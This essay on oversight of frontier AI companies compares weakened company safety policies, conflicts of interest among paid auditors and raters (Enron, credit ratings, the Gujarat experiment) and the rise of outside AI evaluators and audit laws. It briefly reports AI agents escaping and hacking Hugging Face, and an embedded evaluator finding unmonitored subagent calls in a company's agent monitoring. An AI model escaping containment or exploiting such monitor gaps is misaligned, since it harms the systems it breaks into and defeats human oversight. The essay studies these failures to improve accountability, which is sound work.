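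thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment and had told the critic to hold the company to it. Anthropic's argument about competition is a serious one, but it was just as available in 2023, when the company made the promise. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

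The July 2026 change is more technical. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if AI systems would normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times more powerful in that year.

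The July version clarifies that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. This is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if its models have both crossed this threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic's own definition therefore helps determine when a review is compulsory without a request from the trust. The company could have asked an independent reviewer about the change to that definition.

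Google's framework has been flexible from the start. Google tests its models against "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google may change the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the real danger is still distant. It may also treat weak safeguards on rivals' models as a reason to think that releasing its own would add little risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase. Any one company could defend this reasoning, but if all of them adopt it, their standards will drift towards those of the least careful company.

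Companies sometimes make their rules stricter. An amendment gave Anthropic's trust its powers over outside reviews, and OpenAI promised after the August pause to change its framework to extend its safeguards across training. But nobody outside the companies can require either kind of change.

### The companies' defence

The companies' best argument for testing their own models is that nobody else can do it as well. Their staff can read a model's full reasoning, inspect its internal activity and test it repeatedly during training. No outside inspector would have noticed the September escape within 15 minutes, and an approval process that took months would not keep up with models that change every few weeks.

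The companies have also published findings that embarrassed them. OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident in detail, and Anthropic admitted that it completed some evaluations three days late in the first year of its policy. But the delay was trivial, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. The agent cases and the Critical rating for Astra are better evidence of candour, though the company still chooses what to publish.

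Outsiders have repeatedly found things that the companies missed. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed in their models. Its July test also revealed conduct that Anthropic had missed in Mythos 5, which the company was already supplying to selected organisations. In April 2026, outside researchers examined a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were not capable of scheming, or secretly working against their developers. The researchers raised new concerns that materially affected how far anyone could rely on the safety case.

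These findings suggest that a second set of testers is worth having even when the first is skilled and honest. They do not prove that outsiders are better testers, because nobody publishes a full list of what the companies caught first. OpenAI seems to agree that a second set is useful. It invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how it began letting outside evaluators work inside the company in November.

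The case for letting companies test their own models is much stronger than the case for letting them decide alone whether to approve them. Boeing's engineers understood the 737 MAX better than anyone at the FAA, but that did not make them the right people to approve it. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, although its own managers do so for now.

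*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in oversight, including in independent verification of safety claims, controls on models that companies use internally, protection for whistleblowers and the power to stop a dangerous model. AI companies have their own version of each of these safeguards, but their managers can usually decide when to apply it.

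## Examiners paid by the firms they examine: accounting, credit ratings and pollution

A company that does not expect people to take its word can pay an outsider to examine it. Public companies pay accountants to check their accounts, borrowers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and some Indian factories pay for pollution audits that the law requires. These examiners usually have no earlier work of their own to defend, but they want the client to hire them again. An examiner whom the client can replace therefore has a financial reason to report favorably, much as the mayor in *Tumey v. Ohio* had a financial reason to convict because he earned a fee only when he did.

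The best evidence on how to deal with this conflict of interest comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Accounting has tried more remedies than any other field, but with less convincing results.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax services.

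Critics concentrated on the $27 million, but the $25 million audit fee was also a strong reason to keep the client happy. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron and decided to keep it. One of them noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an Andersen expert on accounting rules, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on the company. Enron therefore chose its audit firm and also influenced which of the firm's experts would judge its accounts.

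Defenders of letting clients pay usually argue that an audit firm will not risk its reputation for one client. Andersen lost its reputation, and almost all its clients, after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. (The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) The threat of such a loss evidently had too little effect on the partners who handled Enron, perhaps because their careers depended on Enron more than the firm did.

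### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act left companies paying their auditors and tried to limit the damage in other ways.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, designing financial systems and running internal audits. Tax advice remained legal if the client's directors approved it. Research is mixed on whether selling other services corrupts audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying more of these services were more likely to narrowly meet profit forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between the fees and an auditor's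 willingness to warn that a client might fail.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for financial systems or internal audits, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections. All three studies compare companies that chose how much to buy, so none can prove much about cause. The ban is easier to defend on the ground that an auditor who designed a client's accounting system would be checking their own work.

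Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records, which are unusually useful because they list the corrections that auditors demanded before publication. Auditors demanded more corrections in the outgoing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Partners may be more careful when a colleague is about to see their files. However, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found little benefit from a fresh partner in the United States, and no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed.

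When an audit firm assigns a new partner to a client, that partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Three former chairmen of the SEC therefore told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms, but Congress did not require it. The European Union now requires companies to change firms, normally after ten years.

The Act also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. Klein's *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (2002) had found less earnings manipulation at companies whose audit committees were more independent, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have both. Many of the auditors interviewed for Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright's *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010) said that committees had become more active but that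 managers still had a large say in hiring and dismissing the auditor. The audit committee is also part of the company being audited, so the separation is only internal.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The most ambitious remedy was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects samples of each audit firm's work and punishes violations. It combines these functions much as the Federal Trade Commission does, but the SEC can review its penalties. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy on public companies and securities brokers, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

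Some foreign governments would not let the board inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States by whether the board could inspect their auditors. Companies whose auditors it could inspect manipulated their profits less, and their auditors were more likely to report weak financial controls and to warn that a client might fail. The auditors had not chosen whether to face inspection, so this is better evidence than most, but the countries that refused may have differed in other ways.

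The published inspection reports seem less useful. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that companies did not use them to judge the quality of audit firms. Inspection also depends on secrecy. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board was about to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges over this and other misconduct.

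The levy prevents companies from cutting off the board's funding, but the SEC can still do so because it must approve both the levy and the budget. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), the board had survived an attempt in Congress to eliminate it. CFO Dive reported that the SEC cut the levy by 18.4%, to $306 million, in January 2026. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as saying that the levy "functions as a tax".

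The board's budget was $399.7 million in 2025 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*) and $362.1 million in 2026. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still review (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The PCAOB expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 during 2026 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*).

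The SEC has also replaced most of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor who held senior posts at EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board has since proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

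Some of these changes suggest tougher oversight, although as a whole they look like a retreat. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes five new enforcement teams, and Umesh reports that the board wants its inspections to find bad audits faster. It is too early to tell whether the inspections have become more lenient.

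### Credit ratings before and after 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or were of lower quality, where one would expect an agency to be most tempted to inflate its ratings.

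The problem became much worse when banks began packaging risky mortgages into securities. A bank could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this shopping as a warning to those who want AI companies to pay for their own evaluations. Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest, because the bank picks whichever one happens to be too optimistic.

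The agencies' own decisions also contributed to the failure of their ratings. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of other debts. A leading agency had often given its top rating, AAA, to a larger share of a security than its own main model supported. The securities with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. According to the official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), agencies ultimately downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006.

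Bad forecasts also contributed to these failures, since the agencies, like most banks, did not expect house prices to fall nationwide. But two further studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure mattered. One found that an agency's internal monitoring staff judged these securities more accurately than the more business-minded staff who rated them. The other compared the ratings of an agency paid by issuers with those of an agency paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

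In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that they would earn something even if the bank then chose a rival. In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for a much bigger change, proposed by Senator Al Franken, under which an independent board would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never set up the system. It later introduced another internal separation by forbidding an agency's sales staff to take part in ratings.

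The issuer-pays model survived partly because the alternatives also have problems. If investors pay for a rating, others can use it for free once it leaks. Investors are not neutral either, since a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds benefits from generous ratings. Opponents of Franken's plan argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. These objections were reasonable, and nobody then had good evidence on whether assignment worked.

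### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

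Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator ignored most of the reports, and manufacturers sued to end the scheme because it was useless. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the regulator to act on the auditors' findings.

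By then the researchers and the regulator were already testing a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
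3. Engineers from independent colleges measured 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

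| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as legal over those the engineers found legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

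Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors often invented figures just below the limit, probably because very low readings would have looked suspicious. They did this even for some plants that were much cleaner than reported, because making up a reading within the limit was cheaper than taking one.

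Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The researchers also measured these firms' errors against the engineers' measurements and found a difference in the same direction, but it was less certain.

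Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Accurate reports made little difference at the others, which were unlikely to face a serious penalty. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

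### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part alone. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or surprise checks.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, while reports from plants under the old rules hardly changed. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although something else could have changed then. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise check at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at other such plants, which is tentative evidence that the checks worked too.

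Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay, checks and random assignment depend on one another. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could take the higher pay without doing more accurate work. Checks would be weak if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning from economic theory is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

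The study also lasted only two years, and according to the paper, auditors might eventually start colluding with the engineers who check them. The design would need to change for other fields. For example, a financial auditor might need an assignment of several years because it takes time to learn a large company's books.

Gujarat adopted much of the package anyway. Its regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also accepted a predetermined fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then issued national rules that require auditors to be randomly assigned to projects and bar them from examining their own earlier work. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits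 that an auditor undertakes "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company), and this could become a large loophole.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The top three rankings depend heavily on the Gujarat package, so their order is partly a judgement. Re-inspection comes first because evidence from accounting separately supports it. Assignment ranks above pooled payment because a client that can still choose its examiner can reward leniency with more work, no matter who pays.

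| Rank | Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Re-inspection | Part of the Gujarat package. Auditors open to US inspection did better work | Fails if examiners learn which work the inspectors will check |
| 2 | Assignment by a third party | Part of the Gujarat package | Untested alone, and depends on an honest assigner |
| 3 | Pooled payment | Part of the Gujarat package. S&P's ratings rose when issuers began paying | Weak if the client still chooses |
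| 4 | Rotation | Helped in China, but made little difference in the United States | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports |
| 5 | Ban on side business | Mixed | Leaves the main fee in place |
| 6 | Disclosure | Very little | People may not act on what they learn |

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the most popular, but it has a poor record. Enron published its payments to Andersen in the spring of 2001, months before it collapsed, and investors before 2008 could easily find out that issuers paid for ratings. Disclosure can even make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. They exaggerated more when this was disclosed to the volunteers, who did not discount the advice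 enough to make up for it.

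## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate once factories could no longer choose them or set their pay. AI companies still choose most of their outside evaluators and auditors, and usually decide what they may see and publish. But outside examination grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their offices, Illinois made yearly audits compulsory from 2028, and the White House secured agreements from six companies to hire outside auditors.

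### Testers, embedded evaluators and licensed firms

Most outside evaluations so far have been by invitation, with the company deciding whom to invite and for how long. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain that invited testers typically send a model requests and read its replies through an interface, much as a customer's software would. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have withheld details about their models and given testers very little time.

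Testing a model through an interface can show what it can do, but reveals little about how the company uses it. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they got out through a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems. Someone testing the same models from outside would have had little chance of finding that weakness.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can read internal records, question staff and test the company's safeguards where they run. The third form is the independent verification organisation (IVO) or registered auditor, which works with a government's approval.

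| | Invited tester | Embedded evaluator | Licensed IVO or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company | The company | Usually the company, from a list of approved bodies |
| Who pays | The company, or the tester's own donors or government | The company, in Accenture's case | Usually the company |
| Who controls access and time | The company | The company, under terms agreed in advance | Partly the law |
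| Who may publish | Depends on the contract | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | Depends on the law |

### METR and the right to publish

METR, the non-profit that planned to review the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One was a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers an agent starts) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within a day.

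METR's next embedded assessment was harder. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could address gaps in early drafts of their report. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

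METR has shown that it will publish findings a company dislikes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, the original and one that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and recommended the original. This was sensible, because if a company corrects its report before anyone sees it and only a review of the corrected version appears, the public never learns how weak the first version was.

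How much of these outside reviews the public would see became a more open dispute in the autumn. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Reuters story about it from October 13. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. This was an improvement, because Anthropic had held that veto over METR's review of another part of a risk report earlier in the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

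On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the subject of the threshold the company had narrowed in July. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material.

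Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because rivals could learn from an account of how a company speeds up its research. However, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

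Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed narrower limits in September. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, a company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" is a broad category that would probably have covered most of what Anthropic removed in November. A better solution might be to show the complete report to a second evaluator or a government body, which could say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

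Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the AI companies, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

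METR's record is a fairly good answer to the complaint that AI companies capture their outside evaluators, since a captured evaluator would probably not have said publicly that Anthropic's risk report failed to support its conclusion. Anthropic's policy also excludes reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, though no rule can do much about friendships between reviewers and staff.

The complaint that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, government examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. These examiners and inspectors have legal powers, and a bank cannot make its examiners leave. METR has no such powers and works at Anthropic with the company's permission.

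### Accenture, which sells Claude and evaluates it

Accenture is a large consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture now offers its clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts", and the two companies have launched a cybersecurity platform.

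On September 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would also evaluate Claude. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

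Suppose Faculty found that Claude sometimes switched off security checks in customers' computer systems. Consultants at Accenture, Faculty's parent company, would be trying to sell Claude to new clients at the time, and existing clients would want to know whether the systems Accenture had already installed were safe. Faculty might still report the problem honestly, but Accenture would lose money if it did, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation.

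Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that when Anthropic announced this funding, it said the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that the money should come from elsewhere, but its excuse is not very strong. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million, to pay for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Even so, Anthropic, which is willing to spend $1 billion on evaluation, could have started with something similar and invited its competitors to contribute.

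The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stops auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. Similarly, Kalkar and colleagues want to stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Neither restriction would address Accenture's larger conflict of interest, which comes from selling other clients help with Claude. The EU's AI Act fits this case better because it requires a notified body to be independent of anyone with an economic interest in the system it assesses.

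Anthropic's standard, published in October, is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is not very dependent on Anthropic's money. Even if it received the entire billion dollars, that would be $200 million a year, and Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion. Operational dependence is more of a problem because, according to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software.

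Faculty's managers may also depend on the contract far more than Accenture does, like the Arthur Andersen partners who handled Enron.

There are reasonable arguments for using Accenture. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. A firm of that size can also hire and train people faster than a small non-profit. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This makes Accenture less reliant on Claude's success, but it also gives the firm a stake in two competing products.

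Besides Accenture, Anthropic works with METR and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and either might notice something that Faculty had left out. Accenture could reduce the conflict further by publishing the contract and by keeping anyone who sells Claude out of Faculty's chain of command, though evaluation and sales would still be separated only within one company.

### The White House Accord

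Eleven days after the Accenture announcement, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to Anthropic, one of these commitments is to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

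Each company will have chosen its auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor has to check. This order is a little odd, because an auditor normally checks a company against a standard. An auditor who starts work in early January will have little to use except the company's own safety framework, though the gap is short and the auditor could spend it learning how the company works.

The more serious gap is that no federal rules define when an AI auditor is "independent". For financial auditors, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules define which financial, employment and business relationships rule out independence. Anthropic could presumably name Accenture as its auditor and consider the promise kept. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the accord for endorsing a system in which the companies choose and pay for their own evaluations.

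The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies meet the deadline, all six will have an outside auditor within about three months of the signing, whereas Illinois does not require audits until 2028. But the accord is voluntary, so it can lapse whenever a company or a president loses interest in it.

### State laws and federal bills

Several states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The table follows the survey by Kalkar and colleagues and adds the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act.

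| Law or bill | Who must have an examination | Who approves the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency, which designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named body |
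| Connecticut HB 5222 (May 2026) | Nobody, since the pilot is voluntary | The Department of Consumer Protection, which may choose up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, not law) | The largest developers, every six months | A Commerce Department official |

California will approve examiners without requiring companies to hire them, while Illinois will require companies to hire an examiner but not one that has been approved. To become an IVO in California, an organisation must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", so the state can reject a firm with serious conflicts of interest. A reputable developer might prefer an approved IVO, but a developer that wanted an easy examination could hire an unapproved examiner or none at all.

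Illinois has the strongest audit duty, but its safeguard for auditor independence is the vaguest. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier AI companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, "financially independent" can hardly rule out an audit fee, but it is harder to decide how much other business with these companies is too much. Accenture would be a good test case. Without a body that approves auditors in advance, the question may not come up until after an audit has gone wrong.

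The Illinois audit also checks only compliance with a section of the law that requires the developer to publish a safety framework. An honest auditor could give a good report to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. By one count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a company might release six between one yearly audit and the next. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to examining how a company makes decisions than to checking any particular model.

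In Connecticut, a company whose system passes an IVO's assessment can use that as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This is a clever way to get companies to volunteer, but it also gives them a financial reason to look for the most lenient of the five IVOs. The state sets the risk standards itself, which should limit how much the IVOs can differ in leniency.

Ohio is considering a bill with one of the clearest provisions on independence. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to be independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if it stopped being independent. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

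Some federal proposals would make evaluators less accountable. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This might encourage cautious firms to enter the market, but people harmed by a careless assessment could not have sued the IVO. Anthropic has circulated a bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

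### Four proposals

Four proposals go further than the laws. They differ mainly on how deeply outsiders should examine a company and how to stop the company from influencing them.

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

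Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work on site at AI companies continuously, with the same access as employees doing similar work, so that they can see more. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. If the company ignored a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

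Kalkar and colleagues distrust embedding evaluators in AI companies because they fear that, once evaluators get used to working there, the companies will end up deciding which questions are worth asking. They also want IVOs to examine both catastrophic harms and ordinary ones, such as those from software that screens job applicants. An evaluator outside the company would probably have missed the unmonitored subagents at Anthropic, but one who shares an office with the developers for years may come to see things as they do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should regularly review the embedded team's findings.

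The proposals also have different rules on conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not choose one.

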